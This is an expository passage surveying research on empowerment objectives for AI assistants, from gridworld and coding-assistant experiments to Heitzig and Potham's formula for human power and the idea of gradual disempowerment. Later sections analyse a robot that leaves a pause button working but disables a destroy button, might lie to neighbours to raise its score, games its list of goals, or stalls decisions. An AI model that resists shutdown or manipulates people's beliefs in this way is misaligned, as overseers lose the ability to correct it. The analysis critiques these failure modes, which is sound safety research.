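Commenters also described people who deliberately reduce their options, such as tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. Cannell thought the tourists were exchanging one kind of power for another, since they come home with knowledge and a good story. The hardest case was a person who decides to die after centuries of a full life. Cannell accepted that an AI devoted to that person's empowerment would oppose this, and argued that any fully aligned AI would too. Another commenter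 pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries and thought it was sometimes the right choice. This disagreement is about values, so calculating the person's options cannot settle it.

### Helpers in simulated worlds

One commenter noted that an experiment had already produced a version of the spending problem. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trained assistants with a bonus for the user's empowerment on top of an ordinary reward. It illustrates the idea with a robot that operates four doors. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal may guess door B when the person wants door C, while a robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both. It gains nothing by opening door A, which is too small for the person, or door D, which leads to the same place as C.

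They compared the two approaches on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. Only the assistant can move the blocks, and it cannot see where the person wants to go. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57) |
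| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from all possible squares | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither made progress. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block away.

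When the list of goals was short and correct, though, goal inference was just as reliable and faster. Du and colleagues therefore suggested combining the methods. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) takes the opposite approach to empowerment by giving the assistant an explicit record of a person's goals. The record includes who is responsible for a goal, which broader aims it serves and what steps the person is taking. The assistant revises its guidance when goals conflict or circumstances change.

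Du and colleagues also tested their method with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a marked site. An AI copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the site. People landed successfully in 17% of attempts with a copilot trained in the ordinary way and in 33% with one trained with the empowerment bonus, mainly because the second copilot kept the craft slow and stable. Players also rated their control higher with the second copilot, at 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions.

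When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft can go in more directions from the air than from the ground. Cannell replied that the game was too short to test his argument, and that if fuel were limited and a safe landing meant years of further life, landing would also be the best way to keep options open. That is true of an astronaut with years ahead, but some people want to end up somewhere with fewer options than they had on the way.

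The experiment also used a crude measure. Du and colleagues simulated ten random continuations from each state and calculated how widely the lander's final positions varied. Because the player and the copilot flew the same craft, this calculation could not separate the player's influence from the copilot's.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn just by watching. They measured the "choice" of the agent it helps, called the leader, by the number of states the leader can reach within a set number of steps. They justified this with Turner and colleagues' theorems about power. Those theorems are usually cited as a warning about AI, but they also suggest that giving a leader more options will usually help it, if most goals favour having more options.

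In one test, the helper had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the leader, and it learned to do so if it looked far enough ahead. In another, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a narrow corridor and needed no help. Far-sighted helpers kept out of the way, but some short-sighted ones blocked the entrance. An agent in a narrow corridor has few places to go in its next few steps, so by their measure they were protecting the leader from a poor choice. Looking further ahead solved the problem because the leader could walk out of the corridor again. If the corridor had been one-way, entering it would have reduced the leader's options however far ahead the helper looked.

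In two larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler measure, the entropy of the leader's next action. One game had apples that two agents could only pick together, and the leader earned almost as much as it did with a helper trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader better than helpers trained on its reward. The researchers attributed this to the measure giving helpers feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changes much less often.

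This measure also falls when the leader favors one option, even if the others remain open. A leader equally likely to turn left or right at a junction has an entropy of 1 bit. If it becomes 99% likely to turn left, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. A helper trained on this measure would therefore have a reason to keep the leader undecided.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, also based their measure on what a person actually does. Whereas ordinary empowerment counts the most influence a person could have, *effective* empowerment counts only the influence they have with their present behaviour:

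effective empowerment = average of Σ γᵗ × I(person's action at step t; a later state)

Suppose a building has four doors leading to different places. Two are locked, and a person uses the other two equally often. Unlocking the locked doors raises ordinary empowerment from 1 bit to 2, but effective empowerment stays at 1 bit until the person starts using them. An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment therefore gets no reward for options the person ignores, such as the keystrokes that would transfer somebody else's cryptocurrency. But it also has no direct incentive to keep a fire exit clear if the person has never needed one.

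Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the square of the average reward the person obtains. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state, and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The second assumption is unrealistic, since someone in a kitchen is much more likely to want dinner than a fire. The bound also applies to an average over possible goals, so an assistant could do well by this standard and still be little help to a particular person. In experiments, the method outperformed earlier ones on simple benchmarks and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

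### Stopping where the programmer has a decision to make

Most of these assistants helped simulated people move around. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to language models that help people write code. Coding assistants often suggest a large block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, and a programmer who accepts it has to find and fix the error. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

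The training data consist of finished programs. For each one, the method picks a random point and treats everything before it as what the programmer has written so far. A language model then estimates how likely each possible length of the remaining text is. It sees only the code up to that point and not the problem the program is supposed to solve. The method selects the longest continuation that is still likely enough:

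i* = the largest i for which −log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η

A token is a short piece of text, p is the probability that the model gives those tokens, and η is a threshold set by the designer. The rule is equivalent to keeping p above 2^−η. At η = 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability of at least about 80%. The assistant is then trained to produce exactly that continuation and stop.

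Suppose a programmer has typed "for i in" at the start of a loop. The probabilities might be:

| Next piece of text | Its own probability | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| range | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| ( | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| n | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ): | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| first word inside the loop | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| second word | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| third word | 0.50 | 0.05 |

At η = 0.32, the suggestion ends after the colon, so the programmer decides what the loop will do. A higher threshold allows longer suggestions. At η = 4, the suggestion continues as long as its total probability is above one in sixteen, so here it includes the first two words inside the loop. Small uncertainties also add up. If every token is 99% likely, the lower threshold still ends the suggestion after 22 tokens, even if the programmer has had no decision to make.

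The method is linked to empowerment because the mutual information between the programmer's next token and the later text can't exceed the entropy of that token. If the token is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over how the program turns out. Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy from a single example, as the negative logarithm of the probability of what the programmer wrote. By completing low-entropy text, the assistant brings the programmer sooner to a point where their next action may matter.

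The inequality doesn't work in the other direction. A variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, but the assistant will still stop there. A predictable choice can also be important. If 90% of programmers sort a list in ascending order, an assistant with η = 0.32 may well suggest that, and the other 10% have to notice that it isn't what they want. The calculation also covers only one action at a time, whereas Myers and colleagues added up a person's influence over the future.

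Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated programmer, a larger language model that could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of its own. On 554 competitive programming problems, they compared assistants trained with Empower to the same assistants without extra training and to assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

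| Assistant model | Gemma 3 27B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama 3.3 70B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in every case, but its lead varied with the simulated programmer. For Qwen3 8B, the lead shrank from 7.7 percentage points to 2.0, about one standard error. A higher acceptance rate did not always mean an assistant was more useful. With Llama 3.3 as the programmer, assistants limited to ten tokens had more of their suggestions accepted than Empower but solved fewer problems.

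The researchers then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant used Empower, and the other was the same model without the Empower training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

Fourteen of the 18 people said they would prefer to use the Empower assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion instead of 12.9. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person and the other assistant about 333, and Empower's were about half as long. Going by these averages, each person accepted slightly fewer suggestions from Empower, about 17 compared with 21, but rejected roughly 120 fewer, so much of the benefit may have come from fewer interruptions.

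For this study, the researchers set η to 4 because people in a pilot had liked that version. The assistant that people preferred was therefore much bolder than the one in the simulations, and it sometimes wrote past a point where the programmer had a decision to make. The researchers measured preferences, acceptance and deletions, but did not report whether people's finished programs worked better. Participants had spent 25 minutes on the problem before using either assistant, so they probably had a clear idea of what they wanted to write. Someone with a less definite plan might prefer an assistant that suggests one.

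### People the assistant does not serve

An assistant that doesn't take its user's goals into account will help a burglar as readily as anyone else. But other people can lose out even if the user means no harm. For example, an assistant that keeps a manager's options open might reserve all the best meeting rooms, so that nobody else can use them.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study this effect on a bystander, a person affected by an AI assistant that is working for someone else. They add up the bystander's effective empowerment over time, with later steps discounted, and compare two assistants in the same surroundings:

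disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

If the result is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

This measure detects some losses that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation would miss. If a hospital robot takes a patient to the garden whenever its schedule allows and ignores the patient's requests, the patient can still end up there but cannot influence when.

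Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when such losses occur. They define a trade-off action as one that raises the user's empowerment by at least a certain amount and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. If the trained assistant takes these actions more often than the reference assistant, by a discounted total of η, the extra actions lower the bystander's empowerment by at least η × δ. The bystander is worse off overall if gains from everything else add up to less than that. For example, if a discounted total of ten extra trade-off actions each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 bits, the bystander has a net loss whenever the other gains are less than 2 bits. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it shows that the outcome depends on how often the assistant takes harmful actions, not only on whether they are available.

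To see how often this happens, the researchers generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, which reappeared elsewhere once they reached it, and boxes could block their way. The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They used four levels of capability, with 100 layouts for each. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence.

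| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two rows could not easily be. The objective mattered more when the assistant could do more. However, an assistant that maximised empowerment harmed the bystander less often when it had the greater ability to move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

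The power to freeze the bystander widened the gap because the two assistants treated the bystander's movements differently. Yang and colleagues suggest that these movements were noise to the goal-inferring assistant and interfered with the user's progress, so freezing the bystander removed that noise. The other assistant calculated its objective by simulating futures in which the bystander moved at random, so it already accounted for the movements and had less to gain from stopping them.

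If this explanation is right, the method of estimating the user's empowerment protected the bystander. An assistant that could predict exactly when the bystander would get in the way might have more reason to freeze them. If the reference assistant picked among all the available actions at random, it also sometimes froze the bystander, which would make the empowerment-maximising assistant look better by comparison.

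To find out how bystanders lost influence, the researchers looked at the layouts with the greatest losses. An assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal itself. One that could also pull boxes sometimes arranged them into a narrow passage and stood in the middle of it. In a layout where the bystander began trapped in a corner, an assistant that could move any box never freed the bystander, because the user's goal never appeared there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

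The trapped bystander again shows how much depends on the baseline. The assistant did nothing to the bystander, so compared with inaction it caused no loss. It counts as disempowering the bystander here because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. The choice of reference assistant therefore implicitly decides whether a personal assistant has a duty to help strangers.

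Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy called joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 other layouts, where people had to fetch a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Joint empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less, so a user who could choose between the two assistants might well pick the one that served only them.

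The sum gave both people equal weight, though the researchers acknowledge that it isn't obvious whom to favour. The assistant would also have to know what actions every bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd. The experiment simulated people with path-planning programs that never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant, whereas a real bystander might complain or buy their own assistant.

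Adding up people's empowerment can also produce very unequal results. For example, a sum ranks 4 bits for the user and 0.5 for the bystander above 2 bits each. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* lists three gaps in earlier work on empowerment: it has no way to combine several people's power, and its measure ignores both people's limited rationality and whether they can achieve their goals.

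## An objective for the power of many people

Before anyone can combine several people's power, they need a number for each person. The obvious number is how many options the person has, and economists have worked out what using it commits one to. They call a menu of options an opportunity set. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank such sets by the freedom they offer, and started from three axioms:

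- All menus with only one item offer the same freedom.
- A menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that anyone who accepts all three axioms has to rank menus by the number of items. By the first axiom, tea alone offers as much freedom as a train ticket alone. By the third, adding coffee to both keeps them equal, so "tea or coffee" offers as much freedom as "train ticket or coffee". The coffee can be replaced with a bus ticket by the same reasoning, so any two menus of two items offer equal freedom. The same argument extends to longer menus.

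Pattanaik and Xu called this principle "naive", and near-duplicate options illustrate the problem. Under it, a train alone and a blue car alone offer equal freedom. If a red car is added to both menus, the third axiom implies that a choice between a train and a red car offers no more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. Critics replied that a second colour adds little or no freedom. Some proposed counting only the options that matter to the menu, and others proposed measuring how far apart the options are. Both methods require information about what the options are like, and a ranking by distance can conflict with a ranking by number. Someone also has to decide which options to list as possible. In *Freedom*, a set of lecture slides, Ryan (2012) notes that taking the list as given means ignoring "negative freedoms", which concern interference by others.

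In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham count goals instead of options and weight each goal according to how well the person could attain it. They combine everyone's results into an objective for an AI system, which they call a robot. The robot has a list of possible goals, a model of how the world changes, and a model of how each person would behave if they had a given goal. It has no information about what anyone actually wants and doesn't try to infer it.

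### One person's power

A goal here is a set of states of the world in which it counts as attained. The person's capability for a goal is 1 if the goal already holds, and 0 if everything has ended without it. Otherwise it is

capability now = γₕ × average capability at the next step

where γₕ is a discount factor for the person. If a resident wants to be on the third floor, and the lift takes two steps but works only eight times in ten, their capability at γₕ = 0.9 is 0.9² × 0.8, or about 0.65. The average depends on the model of how the person would really behave, mistakes included. A door with a code that the resident doesn't know therefore adds almost nothing to their capability, and neither do the keystrokes that would transfer a stranger's cryptocurrency.

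Heitzig and Potham derive part of this formula from axioms. For example, capability must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and it may depend only on the probabilities of what happens. A family of formulas satisfies these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham picked the simplest, a choice they describe as pragmatic.

One person's power combines their capabilities for all the goals on the list:

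power = log₂ Σ capability^ζ

The axioms determine more of the formula here. If a person's capability for some goal is the same in two situations, that goal must not affect which situation gives them more power. This leads to a sum with a separate term for each goal. Delaying all goals equally must not change the ranking of situations either, so each term must be a power of the capability. The logarithm follows from requiring that power in two unrelated parts of life add up.

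The exponent ζ, the reliability parameter, is a value judgement. One axiom requires it to be greater than 1, so that making a fairly attainable goal more certain is worth more than making an unlikely one slightly less unlikely. Compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two further outcomes. Leaving out discounting and any goal that already holds, their power at ζ = 2 is

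two certain outcomes: log₂ (1² + 1²) = 1 bit

four coin-toss outcomes: log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits

With ζ = 1 both would have 1 bit, which is also the channel capacity in both cases.

Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 for symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits of power. If chance alone picks one of the k outcomes, whatever the person does, they have −log₂ k bits at ζ = 2. This is a weak reason to prefer 2 to, say, 1.5, because the symmetry appears only in a one-step example that leaves out goals that already hold. Another of their axioms requires some goal to hold in every state, which rules out negative power.

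When every goal is either certain or impossible, the formula is Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule on a logarithmic scale, and it has the same problem with near-duplicates. Someone who can either make tea or leave the house has 1 bit of power. If the list of goals includes seven varieties of tea, the same person has eight goals and 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the measure because some goals have many more variations than others. They suggest making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. The result then depends on how finely the model describes the world, as it did for relative reachability and the pieces of the vase. They also suggest that the robot could weight goals by how likely people are to have them, but it would then have to learn what people want.

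It would be easier for a robot that could influence the list to add varieties of tea than to unlock doors. In a follow-up from November 2026, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig confirm the danger, writing that a robot maximising this kind of measure can game the choice of goals. They leave the details and a possible fix to another manuscript.

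The same paper also gives the clearest case for using goals. A robot can let a person either flip seven switches that affect nothing the person could want, or reach any of four goals. The person acts for three steps. With the switches, they can flip one or none at each step, so they have eight choices each time and 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals, they can only decide which one to reach and when, or reach none, which gives 13 possible histories and 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment chooses the switches and blocks all four goals, while one that maximises Heitzig and Potham's measure chooses the goals, which give the person 2 bits on that measure.

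### How long a menu should be

Because the measure includes people's mistakes, more options can leave a person with less power. Heitzig and Potham use a common model of imperfect choice, in which a person picks the item they want from a menu of k with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

The rationality parameter β is 0 for someone who picks at random and grows as they choose more accurately. If each item leads to a different goal, the best menu has about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1) items. For β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is 6.4.

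| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the wanted item | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits |

A robot that maximised channel capacity would make the menu as long as possible. This one offers only six items, and the person still gets the wrong item four times in ten. Whether a menu of six is better than a menu of two depends on how much one minds mistakes, which ζ represents. At ζ = 3, the best menu has only three items.

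### Adding up people

As Yang and colleagues found, an assistant that serves one user can disempower a bystander. A plain sum of everyone's power includes the bystander but takes no account of how evenly the power is divided. Heitzig and Potham use a different total:

everyone's power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × one person's power)

With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits and 1 bit of power score −log₂ (1/8 + 1/2), or 0.68. If both have 2 bits, they score −log₂ (1/4 + 1/4) = 1. A plain sum would be 4 in both cases. The previous section's pair, with 4 bits and 0.5 bits, scores only 0.38.

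The formula follows from axioms similar to those for one person, plus a requirement that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total. The choice of the inequality parameter ξ is again a value judgement, and it determines how well the formula protects a person's last choice. If ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can offset the other falling to zero. But with three people at 1 bit each, one person's fall to zero raises the total if the other two both rise above 2 bits.

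In general, gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who also start with 1 bit can't outweigh the loss of one person's last bit. Extending this protection to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33. At that value, eight billion people with 2 bits each would weigh about as much in the sum as one person with 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham defend their strong aversion to inequality with the idea of minimal individual rights. The formula guarantees such rights in a large population only if the designer chooses a very high ξ.

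### Power over time

The robot's actions also affect people's power later on, and it can't be sure what will happen. The last layer combines everyone's power at each future step, called P here, into one number for the long term:

long-term power = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

E is the average over possible futures, and γᵣ is the robot's own discount factor. The parameter η measures how much the designer minds power rising and falling over time, and ρ measures how much they mind uncertainty. The axioms also allow an ordinary discounted sum over time and an ordinary average over futures. Heitzig and Potham chose the versions that penalise variation because they want the robot to avoid it, so the form of the equation at this layer is partly a value judgement.

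These choices make the robot very cautious. Suppose η and ρ are both 1 and only one step matters. A guaranteed 2 bits then scores 2, while an even chance of 3 bits or 1 scores 1.68. An even chance of 20 bits or none scores almost exactly 1, so the robot would rather give people a guaranteed 1.1 bits.

Two of the axioms require that the total stay the same when an all-powerful person is added, or when a final moment is added at which everybody is all-powerful. Heitzig and Potham included them to focus the robot on people who lack power, but they have the less welcome consequence that a missing person counts the same as an all-powerful one. In the example of two people with 3 bits and 1 bit, removing the weaker person from the list raises the score from 0.68 to 3.

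The same happens with time. Suppose everyone's power stays at 2 bits and γᵣ = 0.9. The long-term score is 2 if the world ends after one step and only 0.56 if it lasts for three. An objective meant to preserve people's choices would favour an early end to the game if the model allowed one. The designer has to keep counting people who have died and treat the end of the world as a state that continues, with people having little power. Heitzig and Potham assume a fixed set of people, and expect questions about population ethics and who counts as human to arise in very large settings.

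### What the robot would probably do

From the finished objective, Heitzig and Potham work out how a robot would behave in a few simple situations. In one of them a person wants the robot to do A or B, but makes a mistake 10% of the time, both when giving an order and when confirming it. The robot decides in advance how many times in a row the person has to state the order. If the person contradicts themselves, the procedure starts again. With γₕ = 0.99, the results are:

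| Times the person states the order | Capability for the action they want | Chance of the wrong action in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.1% |

The robot therefore asks for confirmation once. Asking a second time would prevent a few more mistakes but cause too much delay. If the person is impatient, with γₕ = 0.9, the robot obeys immediately. It never keeps asking forever, because the person could then attain neither A nor B.

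*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, had the robot ask twice in the same situation because it did not discount the time taken by the final, successful round. Both calculations assume that the robot considers only people's present power. The 2025 paper notes that a robot that also valued their later power would ask more often, because delay keeps the decision open for longer. Asking more often might be welcome before an irreversible action, but valuing later power also gives the robot a reason to stall.

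The robot should also make promises about its own behaviour. Suppose it can do one of two tasks. If it just does one, the person has 0 bits. If it offers two labelled buttons and commits to obeying them, an accurate person has 1 bit. If the buttons have no labels, the person must guess and gets the task they want half the time, so at ζ = 2 they have −1 bit, which is worse than having no buttons. Heitzig and Potham prove a general version for a single, perfectly rational person. If that person doesn't care about the commitment for its own sake, a fully maximising robot loses nothing by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway, and usually gains.

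### Pausing and destroying the robot

A working pause button gives the person one more decision, worth about one bit of power, but they lose the robot's help while it is paused. A button that destroys the robot also adds a decision, but pressing it ends the help permanently. Heitzig and Potham conclude that in most cases the robot will leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button. In their numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and γᵣ = 0.99. The robot leaves the pause button working if it expects the person to pause it on fewer than about one step in eleven.

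That calculation does not quite match the objective, however. It raises the number of bits to a negative power, whereas the objective raises 2 to the negative of the number of bits. With the objective as defined and ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1, the robot prefers a working pause button to no buttons at all only if

γᵣ × p × (2^d − 1) < 1

where p is the chance of a pause at each step and d is the number of bits that the robot's help adds. If the help adds 1 bit, this is true for any p, and the robot always allows a pause. If the help adds 10 bits, as in the example, p has to be below about one in a thousand.

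The direction of the result is the same, but the robot's tolerance falls much faster as it becomes more useful. That is a serious weakness, because people most need to be able to pause a very capable system. The robot is less tolerant of the destroy button. Even if the robot's help adds only 1 bit and p is 5%, it leaves that button working only if the chance of someone pressing it at each step is below about one in 550.

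Like the agents that preserve their own options, this robot protects itself, but only because its model predicts that people will be worse off without it. Whether this makes it safer depends on how accurate that prediction is. A robot that overestimates its usefulness will resist being paused when it should let people pause it.

Heitzig and Potham also make several predictions without formal analysis. They expect the robot to follow social norms, such as driving on the usual side of the road, because people make plans expecting others to follow them. It would usually divide resources equally. It would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it thought they very probably wouldn't, and would be even more reluctant to provide the means to harm others.

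### Why maximise only softly

The robot does not always take the action with the highest score. Instead it chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores:

probability of an action ∝ 2^(βᵣ × expected long-term power after it)

The designer sets βᵣ. At βᵣ = 5, if one action scores one bit more than another, the robot is 32 times as likely to choose it as the other. If the difference is a tenth of a bit, the robot is 1.4 times as likely to choose the higher-scoring action. A very large βᵣ would make the robot an ordinary maximiser.

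*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' announcement of a talk by Heitzig, explains why the maximisation should be soft. A robot that fully maximised the measure would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its model of the world and this definition of power. The model will contain errors, and the definition will almost certainly omit some aspects of power that matter. A full maximiser would choose the highest-scoring action, which may score highest only because of such an error, and could push the missing aspects to extremes. A soft maximiser spreads its choices over many good actions, so a small error has less influence.

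A large error in the robot's model is still dangerous. If the error makes a disastrous action look ten bits better than any other, a robot with βᵣ = 5 is about a quadrillion times as likely to choose that action as any one alternative, so it will almost certainly take it. Lowering βᵣ reduces this risk but makes the robot more likely to take actions that its model correctly predicts will disempower people.

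Near-duplicates cause trouble here too, because the robot's caution depends on how the designer describes its actions. Suppose one action is a bit better than each of a thousand others. At βᵣ = 5 the robot takes the best action only 3% of the time, because the others together have far more weight. If the thousand are slightly different ways of doing the same thing, the designer could merge them into one action, and the robot would then take the best action 97% of the time.

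Heitzig and Potham also suggest using the measure without maximising it. A robot could help its user by other means, such as inferring what they want, and take only actions that are not expected to reduce everyone's power in the long run. This is closer to the impact penalties of the earlier sections, but it protects people's abilities instead of the robot's.

### Faults the two authors admit

Under this objective, accurate beliefs count only when they help people attain goals. Suppose two neighbours would both benefit from a flood wall, but each will contribute only if they expect the other to. A robot could falsely tell each that the other has already agreed. Both then pay, the wall protects their homes, and the robot's score rises. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might manipulate people's beliefs about each other in situations like this, where accurate beliefs would lead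 to a worse result. They suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot expects. The penalty would make such lies less rewarding but would not rule them out.

The robot may also gain power for itself. Even if it shares all its research findings, its power may grow faster than people's because only it can understand some of them. The objective contains no term for the robot's power, and the two authors consider it debatable whether such growth is a problem if people gain as well. They argue more generally that it is unclear whether these side effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power. That defence depends on the measure of human power being right, which soft maximisation was supposed to make less important.

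A third fault is that the measure assigns a great deal of power to someone who can attain almost anything by asking the robot, even if they could do very little without it and take no part in decisions. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot's model include a small chance, at every step, that the robot will stop working or even begin to minimise people's power. This would give the robot a reason to leave people able to manage alone. The designer has to choose the probability, and a realistic one may be too small to have much effect.

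The most general fault is what Heitzig and Potham call "wishful thinking". The robot's score depends on its own model of the world, including its estimate of how capable people are. If training favours models that produce high scores, it will favour models that overestimate what people can do. In the menu example, a robot that believes β is 4 when it is 2 will offer 54 items instead of six. It calculates that the person has 3.8 bits of power, but they actually have −0.3 bits and get the item they want about one time in eight. The robot would not discover this from its own score, so somebody has to check the model against what people actually manage to do. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach, including the model and the list of goals.

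### Evidence so far

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* is a theoretical paper, and most of the behaviour it predicts has not yet been tested in experiments. A planned companion paper will estimate the measures in larger worlds and test the approach in practice.

The 2025 version includes one small test. A robot and a simulated person share a gridworld, where a locked door that the person cannot open separates them from a green square they want to reach. The robot doesn't know which square the person wants to reach, and treats every open cell as a possible goal. Heitzig and Potham found that in all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the person's way.

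This shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions from the objective alone. It is weak evidence for the more elaborate parts of the formula, because a simpler reward for the number of cells the person can reach would also favour opening the door. Franzmeyer and colleagues had already used a reward of that kind to train helpers that learned to hold a door open. Because the test included only one person, it also could not show how the robot would divide power among people or whether it would mislead them about each other.

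Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have since compared the measures directly, without training a robot. They generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and every outcome was a goal. They set the reliability parameter to 1. Heitzig and Potham's measure ranked about four in five pairs of states in the same order as empowerment did. The researchers point out that these environments favoured agreement, because none contained useless switches or controls that led to the wrong goal. They do not claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

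## Keeping people involved in decisions

Under Heitzig and Potham's metric, people who can get almost anything by asking a machine have a lot of power, even if they no longer decide much themselves. Any objective that counts what people *could* do has this weakness, because people can keep all their formal powers but gradually stop using them.

Suppose a town councillor can approve or reject each of 100 plans that an AI system draws up in a year. Each decision is a choice between two outcomes, so the councillor has 100 bits of empowerment. If they reject one plan in a hundred, their decisions carry about 0.08 bits each, or 8 bits over the year. If they approve everything, their decisions carry no information, but their empowerment is still 100 bits.

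A low figure doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because a councillor who reads every plan carefully and finds them all good also carries zero bits. The difference between this councillor and one who never reads the plans would only appear if a plan were bad. The town could check by slipping in a few deliberately faulty plans and counting how many the councillor catches.

Rewarding an AI system for involving people is riskier than checking on them now and then. A system that earns reward for every decision a person makes can raise its score by requesting approval for every trivial detail. Cookie notices on websites have had much the same result, since they give people a choice but most click whatever makes the notice go away.

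### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a whole society could end up like the inattentive councillor without any AI system trying to seize power. They say economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

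Their closest real example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a government collects 80 in taxes on people's work and 20 from AI companies. It could save 5 by letting schools decline, but people's output would fall by a tenth and it would lose 8 in taxes, so it keeps the schools. If people's work brings in only 20 and AI companies 80, the government would lose 2 and save 5. Parents can vote against the cuts in both cases, but in the second the government has no financial reason to avoid them, so parents have only their votes to rely on.

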